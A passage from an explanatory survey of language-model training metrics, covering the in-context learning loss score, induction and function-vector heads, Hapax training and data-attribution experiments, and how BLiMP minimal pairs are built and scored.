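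Olsson and colleagues also looked for an outside cause of the phase change and found no scheduled change in the training settings that coincided with it. In the small models, however, the learning rate warmed up over the first 1.5 billion tokens, so the warm-up ended during the phase change. Models trained on the same dataset also saw the same examples in the same order, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 34 independent runs would be. When Olsson and colleagues trained some of the small models only on books, the phase change developed in the same way.

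### Why the score can stay flat while a model improves

After the phase change, the benefit stayed nearly constant, and it was about the same in a two-layer model as in the 13-billion-parameter one. This is strange, because larger models and longer training improve most things language models do.

The arithmetic of a difference explains part of it. The table follows one model through four checkpoints, with invented losses.

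| Checkpoint | Loss at 50th token | Loss at 500th token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.9 | −0.1 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.1 | −0.4 |
| C | 3.0 | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| D | 2.6 | 2.3 | −0.3 |

Between A and B the late loss falls by 0.8 nats and the early loss by 0.5, so the score jumps as it does in the phase change. Between B and C both losses fall by 0.5, so the score stays the same although the model becomes much better at predicting text at both positions. Between C and D the early loss falls by 0.4 and the late loss by 0.3, so the score shrinks even though the model has again improved at both positions.

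Olsson and colleagues checked whether the constant score depended on the two positions they had chosen. They compared the loss at the last token of their models' 8,192-token context with the loss at various earlier positions. The benefit of context varied only slightly between models, whichever earlier position they used. For some positions, the small models gained slightly more from context than the large ones.

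The large models predicted better than the small ones at every position. But most of their advantage appeared within the first ten tokens, and after that the loss fell by a similar amount in models of every size. If a large model is 1 nat ahead of a small one at both the 50th and 500th tokens, subtracting each model's loss at one position from its loss at the other removes the whole advantage. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models may need less information from the text because they already know more about the world.

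The same benefit from context may also be harder to achieve in a better model. Early in training, a model can lower its loss a lot by learning which words commonly follow which. Once it has learned the easy patterns, each further reduction probably takes more sophisticated processing. If so, gaining 0.4 nats from context is harder for the model in the table at C than at B.

Olsson and colleagues call it a mystery why the growing difficulty and the growing ability should cancel out so exactly. They suggest that the information a model gets from context may overlap very little with what it gains from size or further training. The 0.4 nats would then not get harder to obtain, and there would be no cancellation to explain.

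### A score that declines during training

The benefit changes in some models. Kapl and colleagues compared an ordinary 36-layer model of about 3 billion parameters with a depth-grown model and a looped model. The depth-grown model began with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly copying a block of its own layers. The looped model passed the text through one block of layers twice. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

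The benefit shrank during training in all three models, because their predictions improved more at early positions than at late ones. This is the change from C to D in the invented example. One of the three was the ordinary model, so growing and looping cannot be the only cause of the decline. Few-shot performance rose over the same period, so the decline probably does not mean that the models were losing their ability to use context.

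It is not clear why the benefit fell here and stayed flat in Olsson and colleagues' models. The two studies used different training data, evaluation text and architectures. Kapl and colleagues' regular checkpoints for these models were 2,000 steps apart, or about 4.7 billion tokens, so their curves begin near the end of the period in which Olsson and colleagues saw the jump. They note that this spacing is too wide to show induction heads first forming. They also trained each design only once, so small differences between the three models could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain the decline, which appeared in all three.

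Another weakness of the measure is that a higher benefit is not evidence of a better model, or even of better predictions late in a text. In the final scores, the grown and looped models both had a larger benefit than the ordinary model, but they predicted worse than it did at early positions and had not caught up by the 500th token. The looped model was still behind at the end of its 4,096-token context. It gained more from context partly because its worse early predictions left more room to improve.

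Damage to a model can also change the score. Just after one step of layer copying, the benefit in a 1.7-billion-parameter grown model fell to −0.72 nats, which means late tokens had become much harder to predict than early ones. In small models, Olsson and colleagues found that disabling most of the heads that were not induction heads appeared to increase the benefit. They suggest that the damage worsened the model's ordinary predictions, which left more tokens that context could help predict.

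Kapl and colleagues warn that a change in loss in either window can change the score, so they report the average loss in each window separately. The researcher already has both averages from computing the score. If the score jumps, the two loss curves show whether late predictions got better or early ones got worse.

### Plotting loss at every position

The two curves are among 512 that the same calculation produces. Olsson and colleagues plot all of them as a heatmap, with training time on one axis, position in the text on the other, and color showing the loss. Each row shows how the loss at one position changed over training, and the score is the difference between two of these rows. Each column shows how the loss at one checkpoint varied with position.

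The heatmap makes the changes in the invented example easy to tell apart. From B to C, the whole column would shift to lower losses. From C to D, losses would fall more at the 50th token than at the 500th. The score alone would show no change from B to C and an apparent decline from C to D.

General improvement during training can dominate such a heatmap, so Olsson and colleagues also plot the slope of the loss with respect to the logarithm of position. A logarithm is suitable because each additional token matters less as the text gets longer. The 51st token adds 2% to the available context, while the 501st adds 0.2%. The slope measures how much the loss falls for a given percentage increase in context.

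A benefit of 0.4 nats between the 50th and 500th tokens corresponds to an average slope of −0.4/ln(10), or about −0.17, so the loss falls by about 0.12 nats each time the context doubles in length. The score summarizes a heatmap well if the slope is the same at every position. But a slope that is steep up to the 100th token and flat afterward could produce the same score, which would not show that the model made no use of longer context.

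Before the phase change, the loss in Olsson and colleagues' plots largely stopped improving at around the 50th token, but afterward it kept improving well past that point. This is better evidence of a new ability than the score is, because it shows where in the text the gain appeared. The 50th token was also a fortunate choice for the early position, because with the 10th token the score would have included gains that the models were already making before the phase change, and the jump would have been a smaller share of the total.

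The slope at a single position is very noisy, so it is best to group positions first. Kapl and colleagues average their losses in bins that double in width, such as positions 65 to 128 and 129 to 256. If the average loss is 3.20 nats in the first of these bins and 3.08 in the second, the loss has fallen by 0.12 nats over one doubling of position. If the first two positions share a bin, a 512-token example has nine bins, few enough to plot a curve for each.

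### Choosing text, document boundaries and length

The size of the benefit depends on the text, since a document that repeats names or phrases gives a model more to copy. Olsson and colleagues' training data was a mixture of web pages, books and other sources, including about 10% Python code. Yin and Steinhardt used 10,000 examples from the Pile, another large mixture, and Kapl and colleagues used 10,000 long educational web pages. A benefit of 0.4 nats on one of these collections isn't equivalent to 0.4 on another, so researchers should compare checkpoints only on identical text.

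Evaluators should also use documents the model has not trained on. A memorized document becomes easier to predict once the model has read enough to recognize it, which would widen the gap between early and late loss even if the model had not become better at learning from context.

Models that split text into tokens differently are hard to compare even on the same documents. The 500th token may come after 350 words in one model and 400 in another, and loss per token isn't directly comparable when tokens differ in length. Kapl and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter models split text differently from their smaller ones, and the documents were selected separately for each group. Their comparisons between designs of the same size are therefore more reliable than their comparisons of the raw score between sizes.

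Document boundaries can distort the score more subtly. Training pipelines often join short documents to fill the model's context, and an evaluation set cut from such data will contain the joins. Suppose the loss is 2.9 nats 50 tokens into a document and 2.5 nats 500 tokens in. If a new document begins at around position 450 in a quarter of the examples, the model has only about 50 useful tokens of context at position 500 in those examples. The average late loss rises to 2.6, and the measured benefit of context falls from 0.4 to 0.3 even though the model is the same.

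Kapl and colleagues avoid this by giving the model one document at a time. They keep only documents long enough to fill the whole context, so that they average the loss at every position over the same documents. If they included short documents, the early averages would cover all documents but the late averages would cover only the long ones, and the score would partly measure differences between long and short documents. The drawback is that the result applies only to long documents.

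The length of the examples limits what the score can detect. Olsson and colleagues' score uses only the first 500 of the 8,192 tokens their models could read. In Kapl and colleagues' comparison, the grown model caught up with the ordinary one at around the 1,000th token and predicted better after that, which a 512-token evaluation would have missed. Ending at a later token also makes the measured benefit larger. If the loss kept falling by 0.12 nats with each doubling of token position from the 50th to the 8,192nd, the benefit would be about 0.9 nats.

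Some small models have context windows shorter than 500 tokens. For these, a researcher could compare the loss at the 25th token with the loss at the 250th, which keeps the tenfold ratio. However, the model has less context at the 25th token than at the 50th, so the resulting score is not comparable with published ones.

### What a jump in the score can date

A jump in the score marks when a model starts to gain substantially from context beyond the first few dozen tokens. Hoogland and colleagues provide some evidence that the score does not change with just any early learning. They trained a two-layer model with about 3 million parameters and divided its training into stages using a measure of the model's complexity. By step 900 the model had learned which token tends to follow which, and by step 6,500 it had learned common phrases of three or four tokens. The score showed in-context learning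 only between steps 8,500 and 17,000, as the induction heads formed.

A jump can come well after the underlying circuit begins to develop. In the same model, between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that would later form the induction circuit were starting to pass information to one another, but neither their attention nor the model's output had measurably changed. The score therefore marks when the circuit becomes useful for prediction.

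A one-layer model is a useful control because some of the benefit doesn't require heads to work together across layers. Aoyama and Wilcox trained one- and two-layer versions of GPT-2 and found that the models' scores began to diverge between 32 and 64 million tokens, while induction heads were forming in the two-layer model. This divergence isolates the effect of mechanisms that need two layers better than a rise in the two-layer model's score alone.

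The point at which the score jumps in one training run may be far off for another. In the Pythia models, Aoyama and Wilcox found the steepest rise in the score between 1 and 2 billion tokens, more than 15 times later than the divergence in their small models. They report that the timing depends on the number of weight updates as well as the number of tokens, so it changes with batch size. A useful report of a jump therefore gives the training step and batch size along with the token count.

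Other mechanisms may form at the same time as induction heads, so the jump in the score isn't enough to tell which of them caused it. The model may still develop new ways of using context after the jump, even if the score stays flat, and some of these develop long after the first few billion tokens of training.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo-2, a family of open models, on prompts that contained labels. The 1-billion-parameter model could copy a label that recurred in the prompt at the earliest checkpoint tested, after 21 billion tokens. When no label recurred, the model was supposed to give no label, but it gave one on 60% to 73% of such prompts at the first three checkpoints and on 3% to 17% at the last three. The drop came between 315 and 839 billion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model gave a label on only 17% of such prompts at its first checkpoint,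 after 42 billion tokens, so the timing of this skill also varies with the model.

Combining separate pieces of information from a prompt can take longer still. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that defined endings for made-up words. In one, "big" adds "-or" and "many" adds "-nak", and an example gives "zud-or-um" for "big one zud". When asked for "big many wug", the model should answer "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the ending of the closest example will produce "wug-or-um".

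At early checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, blocking the model's attention to the closest example changed its preference between these answers more than blocking its attention to the word "many" did. Blocking "many" came to have the larger effect between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, when the model still could not reliably choose the correct answer. Its accuracy on four-choice questions rose above chance at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it began to write the correct form without being given choices at about 3.6 trillion.

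## Testing by intervention whether the induction and loss scores track one skill

During the phase change, prefix-matching scores and the in-context learning score jump together. Both scores may reflect a single skill, copying repeated text. They may also reflect two skills, with copying helping the model learn the other. Or a third development, such as learning to combine heads across layers, may cause both jumps. Ordinary training runs can't distinguish between these explanations, because the jumps nearly always coincide. Researchers have therefore changed the architecture, removed heads from trained models, left some tokens out of the training loss and altered the training data.

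### Letting a single layer do induction

An attention head sets its attention by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token. To continue "Mrs Dursley ... Mrs", the key at "Dursley" has to carry the information that "Mrs" came just before it, and normally only an earlier layer can supply that. Olsson and colleagues removed the need for an earlier layer with a change they call smeared keys, which mixes each key with the one before it:

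new k(j) = σ(α) × k(j) + (1 − σ(α)) × k(j − 1)

Here k(j) is the key at position j, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each head learns its own α during training. If σ(α) is 0.1, the key at "Dursley" is nine-tenths the key at "Mrs", so a head whose query matches "Mrs" will put most of its attention on "Dursley", the token to copy.

They trained one-layer and two-layer models with smeared keys and compared them with ordinary models of the same sizes. The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, but the ordinary one-layer model did not. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than the ordinary two-layer model.

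The one-layer result is strong evidence that the jump doesn't require a general ability to combine heads across layers, because this model has only one layer. Keys that carry information about the previous token are enough to produce it. However, a head could also use such keys for other purposes, such as attending to whatever follows a colon, so the change doesn't enable only induction. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the jump and that larger models may also use other mechanisms.

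### Removing heads from trained models

Olsson and colleagues also ran more than 50,000 ablations on checkpoints of their small models, removing one head at a time and measuring the change in the in-context learning score. In the attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the benefit of context from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

Most transformers also have MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately and make ablations harder to interpret. Some of the benefit may come from attention and MLP layers working together. Removing one of two heads that do the same job can also have little effect, because the other still does it. One induction head in the six-layer model with MLPs had the opposite effect on the score from the others. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models, and they describe their evidence for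 those models as correlational.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, extended the method to two large models and measured the effect on few-shot accuracy. They ranked heads by prefix matching and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with each head's average output on ordinary text. For comparison, they did the same to randomly chosen heads from the same layers. One task was to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair, like "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. The table shows accuracy after ten worked examples, where guessing scores about 50%.

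| Heads removed | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 1% by prefix matching | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Random 1% | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Top 3% by prefix matching | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Random 3% | 79.7% | 84.1% |

On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples raised accuracy over having none. In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 1% of heads (about ten) cut this gain by 63.8% on a test of whether sentences are subjective, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On a sentiment test, removing the top heads made accuracy with examples lower than accuracy without them. A hate-speech dataset was the only exception to this pattern in that model.

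They then left the heads in place but blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one, such as the labels after colons. On the letter-pair task, blocking this pattern in the top 1% of heads lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy to 65.3%, almost as low as removing the heads did. The heads' contribution therefore depends on an attention pattern that looks like induction.

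These results suggest that few-shot learning relies on induction heads, though Crosbie and Shutova chose heads only by prefix matching and didn't check whether the same heads had other functions. They acknowledge that an ablation can't show that the removed heads are the only ones that matter.

### Separating induction heads from function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt checked for one such function by looking for function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task in the prompt. They recorded each head's average output on prompts that demonstrated a task, such as giving a country's capital. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with the recorded average. A head's function-vector score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer.

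They labelled the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by function-vector score as function-vector heads. Their 12 models ranged from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. The two scores were still related. In most models, a typical function-vector head scored higher on induction than 90% to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

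Because of this correlation, removing heads by one score alone can give misleading results. Suppose a researcher removes 20 induction heads, three of which also carry function vectors, and few-shot accuracy falls from 60% to 45%. The three shared heads may have caused nearly all of the drop, so it is not clear evidence that few-shot accuracy depends on induction. Removing more of the top induction heads makes the problem worse, because it also removes more function-vector heads.

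Yin and Steinhardt excluded the shared heads. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any in the top 2% by function-vector score and removed the next-ranked heads instead. When they removed function-vector heads, they skipped the top 2% by induction score. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to identify the function-vector heads for this test.

When the removed induction heads included some that also carried function vectors, few-shot accuracy fell more than when random heads were removed, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. When those overlapping heads were excluded, removing induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters had about the same effect as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the earlier ablations had attributed to induction an effect that came from heads that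 also carried function vectors. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so results from small models may not carry over to large ones.

The loss-based score, by contrast, depended more on induction heads in the larger models. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head affected the score no more than removing random heads. This is hard to reconcile with the small models that Olsson and colleagues studied, where induction heads accounted for nearly all of the score. However, their clearest results came from models without MLP layers, and they didn't exclude heads that also had a second function.

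Exclusion protects only the top 2% of heads, so a function-vector head in the 95th percentile for induction is still removed. If a head performs induction and also carries function vectors, removing it can't show which role the model depended on. Some heads may carry function vectors partly through induction, in which case skipping them would understate induction's role.

The two studies also use different kinds of tasks. In Crosbie and Shutova's classification tasks, the correct label nearly always appears among the examples, so a head that finds and copies labels can help. In many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from how much copying helps in each set of tasks.

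### How induction heads turn into function-vector heads

Ablating a finished model can't show whether it needed induction heads earlier in training. To study this, Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Many of the final function-vector heads started with high induction scores, comparable to those of the heads that remained induction heads, but lost them as their function-vector scores rose. None of the final induction heads had earlier been function-vector heads.

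One of two explanations Yin and Steinhardt suggest is that induction is an early, simpler version of the function-vector mechanism, and that training replaces it in some heads once the better mechanism develops. This fits the order of events, but it doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

The other explanation is that these heads combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied. If so, function-vector heads with little induction should matter less. But removing them did serious damage, which makes this explanation less likely.

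Neither explanation shows that induction is necessary for function-vector heads. A head might pass through an induction stage only because copying is the easiest thing to learn. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to this one in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. Their training method, Hapax, leaves a token out of the loss if it followed the same token earlier in the context. When "Mrs Dursley" appears twice, Hapax leaves the second "Dursley" out of the loss but keeps it in the model's input. A repeated "Mrs" still counts toward the loss if a different word comes before it.

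An ordinary model and a Hapax model, each with 1 billion parameters, trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens, but Hapax omitted 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. After training, the Hapax model's accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever exceeded 80% on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and its scores rose gradually over 1,800 steps.

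At step 5,000, the Hapax model repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. Training on fewer tokens doesn't explain this loss of copying, because a control model that omitted the same number of tokens at random reached 93.5%.

They then tested 34 few-shot tasks that they call abstractive, in which the model has to produce an answer, such as a country's capital or a verb's past tense, and not just extract it from the question. With five examples, the Hapax model averaged 19.5% accuracy and the ordinary model 20.6%. The Hapax model did significantly better on 13 tasks and the ordinary model on nine. The Hapax model still developed function-vector heads and relied on them.

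Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples and copying can help. Şahin and colleagues therefore repeated the test with examples that never contained the right answer. The table gives average accuracy with ordinary examples and with the answer excluded.

| Tasks | Ordinary model | Hapax model | Ordinary model, answer excluded | Hapax model, answer excluded |
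|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Whole-sentence tasks (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

When the examples left out the correct answer, the Hapax model did better on 26 of the 28 tasks with significant differences. This result overstates its advantage, because if a task has only two labels and the examples leave out the correct one, they all show the wrong label, and a model that copies labels will almost always fail.

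Hapax training also biases the model against repetition. When a pair such as "Mrs Dursley" has already occurred, the next "Mrs" contributes to training only if something other than "Dursley" follows. The model can therefore lower its loss by making "Dursley" less likely there. Of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model. Avoiding earlier labels hurts performance when the right label is among them and improves it otherwise.

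The fairest comparison is on word forms, word meanings and translation, where excluding the answer made almost no difference. The Hapax model did better in both groups, though both models had very low accuracy on translation. Results were similar for larger models with 2.8 billion parameters, which averaged 25.2% accuracy with Hapax and 23.0% with ordinary training.

Abstractive ability also appeared at about the same time with and without Hapax. In two further pairs of runs, accuracy with the answer excluded stayed below 3% in both models until step 3,000 and then rose. The ordinary models' loss-based score had already peaked at step 1,600. At about 2.1 million tokens per step, the gap between that peak and the rise in accuracy is roughly 3 billion tokens, which is long enough to see in a series of checkpoints.

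Yin and Steinhardt, by contrast, saw few-shot accuracy begin to rise when induction heads appeared. Their tasks may have allowed some label copying, which would make accuracy rise earlier. They also had only eight checkpoints, so the timing is approximate.

Şahin and colleagues also trained a stricter version, which treats similar tokens as repeats, such as "National" with and without a leading space. It omitted 52.5% of the tokens, and accuracy at copying random tokens fell by 89%. Average accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%, about half the ordinary model's. Either approximate copying matters for these tasks, or the model lost too much useful training. Their random control matched only the lighter version, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

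### What happened to the loss-based score

In the two further pairs, the ordinary models' benefit from context rose suddenly to 0.45 nats and then settled at 0.42. In the Hapax models, it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, even though few-shot accuracy was rising over much of the same period. The loss-based score would therefore have missed the Hapax models' few-shot learning entirely.

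Avoiding repetition probably pushed the score below zero. A token late in a text is more likely to complete a pair that has already occurred, so avoiding repeats raises a model's loss more at the 500th token than at the 50th.

Copying alone can produce a jump of the usual size. Suppose 10% of the tokens at position 50 and 40% of those at position 500 complete a pair of tokens that appeared earlier, and learning to copy lowers the loss on such tokens by 1.5 nats. The average loss then falls by 0.15 nats at position 50 and by 0.60 at position 500. The benefit of the extra context grows by 0.45 nats, even if the model's use of context improves in no other way.

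Şahin and colleagues removed this effect by computing the score only on examples in which copying could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. On these examples, the jump in the ordinary model's score disappeared, and the score was statistically indistinguishable from the Hapax model's. The jump in the usual score therefore mostly reflects copying, at least on this data.

Researchers can compute the filtered score without rerunning the model if they saved the loss on each token. A token counts as copyable if it and the token before it occurred together earlier in the same example. Filtering leaves fewer examples, so the result is noisier. If 6,000 of 10,000 examples remain, a standard error of 0.04 nats grows to about 0.052. The filtered score may also dip slightly as copying develops, because the filter keeps tokens such as the first "Mrs Potter", where copying gives the wrong answer.

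### Changing the data that teaches induction

Repetition in the training data can also speed up or delay both scores. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each training sample contributed to an induction head in Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters. They used influence functions, a method for predicting how a measured quantity would change if one sample had more weight in training:

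influence of sample z = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here f measures how well the head copies, and ∇f is the direction in which changing its weights improves copying. ∇L(z) is the direction that raises the loss on the sample, and the minus sign reverses it because training lowers the loss. H⁻¹ adjusts for the curvature of the loss. A large positive influence means training on the sample pushes the head toward copying.

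The most influential samples were highly repetitive and included XML, LaTeX, code and gibberish. Chen and colleagues then retrained the models, either duplicating up to about 10% of the samples, chosen by influence, or excluding them from the weight updates. Induction heads formed sooner when these samples were duplicated and later when they were excluded, while doing the same to random samples had no such effect. The scores eventually reached similar levels either way, so these samples mainly affected when induction developed.

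The loss-based score moved in the same direction as the induction score. Chen and colleagues present this as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, although they allow that a hidden common cause is possible. Repetitive text is an obvious candidate because it would strengthen any mechanism that exploits repetition, and the Hapax results suggest that the loss-based score mostly measures the gain from repetition. The experiment links the two scores to copying but not to few-shot learning, because Chen and colleagues didn't test few-shot accuracy. Their loss-based scores also aren't comparable with the usual ones, because they subtracted the average loss over the first 50 tokens instead of the loss at the 50th.

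### Why attention alone is a poor target

Chen and colleagues tried two versions of f, the measure of how well a head copies. One was the prefix-matching score, and the other was how much the head's output directly raised the logit of the token to copy. Samples chosen with the output-based measure sped up induction more.

The difference makes sense because the two measures cover different weights. One set of a head's weights determines where it attends, and another determines what it adds to the current token's vector. Prefix matching depends only on the attention weights, so it can't identify samples that teach the head to write the copied token. The output-based measure covers both sets. It also did better than a control that matched the repeated two- and three-token sequences in the selected samples, so that kind of repetition doesn't fully explain the result.

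Before settling on Hapax, Şahin and colleagues tried adding a penalty for prefix-matching attention to the training loss. One version lowered the prefix-matching scores, but the model could still repeat random sequences because its heads had learned to read the information from a neighboring position. A researcher who looked only at prefix matching would have concluded that the model couldn't copy.

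Tracking a single head can also be misleading. When Chen and colleagues altered the data for the 160-million-parameter model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads mostly changed in the same direction.

### How much of the induction hypothesis survives

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads carry out most in-context learning, in the sense of falling loss, even in large models. The interventions support this well for the jump. Making induction easier made the jump happen earlier, removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated nearly all of the benefit, and Hapax suppressed both copying and the jump. The evidence is weaker for the end of training because, as Olsson and colleagues recognized, new mechanisms can develop while the score stays flat.

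The best argument for the stronger claim, that induction heads also explain few-shot learning, is that these heads do more than copy literally. Olsson and colleagues found one in their 13-billion-parameter model that scored 0.85 on prefix matching and also attended to the matching words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another head, which scored 0.94, was tested on lists that paired months or colors with animals or fruits. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type, even when the words differed. On this view, tests on random tokens measure only the simplest use of a mechanism that can also match and complete by analogy.

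If so, Hapax may have removed less than it seems to, because its main version omits only exact repeats. A head that matches by analogy would still be useful in training, and the stricter version's weak results are what we would expect if this is right. Crosbie and Shutova's blocking experiment also fits this explanation, because in the tasks with word pairs they blocked attention to words that had followed words of the same category.

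However, a few striking heads show what induction heads can do without showing how much of few-shot learning they account for. Yin and Steinhardt's exclusion test suggests that large models can lose most of their pure induction heads with little effect on few-shot learning. But the excluded heads may be exactly the ones that do abstract matching, and no experiment here rules that out.

The Hapax results rule out the simpler claim that few-shot learning can't begin until many strong literal-copying heads have formed. But the Hapax model kept one strong prefix-matching head and about a third of the ordinary model's ability to repeat random tokens, so the results don't show that a model needs no induction at all.

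### Interpreting the scores in a new training run

If prefix matching and the loss-based score jump between the same two checkpoints, the safest inference is that the model has begun to copy repeated text and that copying has become useful on the evaluation data. Accuracy on repeated random tokens should rise at about the same time. The joint jump isn't evidence that the model can learn new tasks from examples. Testing that requires few-shot prompts that don't contain the answers. The best tasks for this are ones in which every item has its own answer, such as translating words, because they avoid the bias that comes from excluding labels.

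If prefix matching rises but the loss-based score does not, the heads may be attending to the right token without promoting it, as many did under Hapax. Their copying scores would show this. The evaluation text may also contain too little repetition for copying to affect the average loss. Counting the copyable tokens at the early and late positions would show whether the loss-based score could have risen.

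If the loss-based score rises while prefix matching stays low, the model may still be copying, but through a different attention pattern. Testing recall on random tokens can check for this. If recall is also poor, a rise in the filtered score suggests that the model is gaining something from context other than exact repetition, such as a better sense of the topic.

Late in training, some heads' prefix-matching scores may decline while few-shot accuracy rises. If recall on random tokens stays steady, measuring those heads' function-vector scores would show whether they have become function-vector heads.

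## Measuring syntax with minimal pairs

Minimal pairs test a model's grammar, whereas the random-token test and the in-context learning score measure how a model uses earlier text in its context. BLiMP, the standard English set of minimal pairs, is best treated as 67 separate probes because their curves over training differ widely.

### Building the pairs

Warstadt and colleagues wrote templates that fix the order of phrases in an acceptable sentence and its unacceptable counterpart. A script fills each template from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items, using annotations that specify which subjects and objects each verb can take. One pair is "Craig explored that grocery store" and "Craig explored that grocery stores". The second sentence is unacceptable because "that" needs a singular noun.

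BLiMP's 67 sets of pairs, called paradigms, fall into 12 categories. Some paradigms test the same rule by changing different words. For example, one changes the noun, as in the Craig sentence, and another changes the determiner, as in "those grocery store".

Some of the generated sentences are odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because both sentences in a pair are equally odd and any difference in probability still comes from the grammar.

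Twenty native speakers chose the more acceptable sentence in five pairs from each paradigm. The majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of the pairs, and individuals agreed in 88.6% of their judgments. A paradigm stayed in the set if the majority was right on at least four of its five pairs, and two paradigms failed. People judged only 335 of the 67,000 pairs, so a template that produces faulty pairs with certain words could have passed.

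### Scoring a pair

The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

log P(s) = the sum of log p(tᵢ | t₁ ... tᵢ₋₁) over all tokens tᵢ in s

A model's accuracy on a paradigm is the share of pairs for which log P(acceptable) > log P(unacceptable).

Syntax tests need to compare sentences in pairs because a grammatical sentence about an obscure subject can be far less probable than an ungrammatical one about the weather. Levy and colleagues (2026) tested 280,000 English and Chinese pairs and confirmed that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair are correlated. Comparing the two cancels much of the effect of what they share, such as a rare name, but not the effect of differences in length or word frequency. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser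 and colleagues (2023) therefore stress that the pairs must control for both.

BLiMP gives both sentences in a pair the same number of vocabulary entries, but their token counts can differ. "Visit" and "drop by" each count as one entry, and a model may split a single word into several tokens. The table shows invented log-probabilities, in nats, for a model that splits "stores" into "store" and "s".

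| Token | "... that grocery store." | "... that grocery stores." |
|---|---|---|
| Craig | −9.0 | −9.0 |
| explored | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| that | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| grocery | −7.0 | −7.0 |
| store | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| s | | −3.5 |
| . | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| **Total** | **−29.0** | **−32.0** |
| **Average per token** | **−4.83** | **−4.57** |

The model passes when sentences are scored by total log-probability, since it gives the acceptable sentence a probability about 20 times higher, but it fails when they are scored by average log-probability per token. The plural adds one token and lowers the total by only 3 nats. This is less than the average drop per token in this sentence, so the unacceptable version gets the better average.

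BLiMP uses the total, which tends to favor the shorter sentence. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ZhoBLiMP*, a benchmark of Chinese minimal pairs, used the average instead, which can reward a sentence for containing extra tokens that are easy to predict. Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMP-RO*, a Romanian benchmark, used a third score, the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), which also adjusts for word frequency:

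SLOR(s) = (log P(s) − log U(s)) / number of tokens in s

Here log U(s) is the log-probability that the sentence would have if each token occurred independently at its overall frequency. Suppose log U is −51 for the acceptable sentence and the extra "s" contributes another −6. The acceptable sentence then scores 22/6, or 3.67, and the unacceptable one 25/7, or 3.57, so the model passes. If "s" were slightly rarer and contributed −7, the unacceptable sentence would score 3.71 and the model would fail.

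The total and the average can rank the two sentences in a pair differently only when the sentences have different numbers of tokens. Counting the pairs with unequal token counts in each paradigm, before running any checkpoints, shows where the choice between total and average could affect the results.

All three scores cover the whole sentence, including words after the point where the grammar goes wrong. Warstadt and colleagues give the example of "The cats are numerous" and "The cats is numerous". A model might prefer the first because "numerous" often follows "are", without having learned that "cats" needs "are". They also compared only the probability of the critical word after a shared beginning. Results were similar overall, but the older model Transformer-XL did much worse on three categories when the score covered the whole sentence. Changing the scoring method partway through a series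 of checkpoints could therefore look like learning or forgetting.

### Chance is 50%, but many paradigms start elsewhere

Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, found that an untrained model scored 51% on the whole benchmark, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

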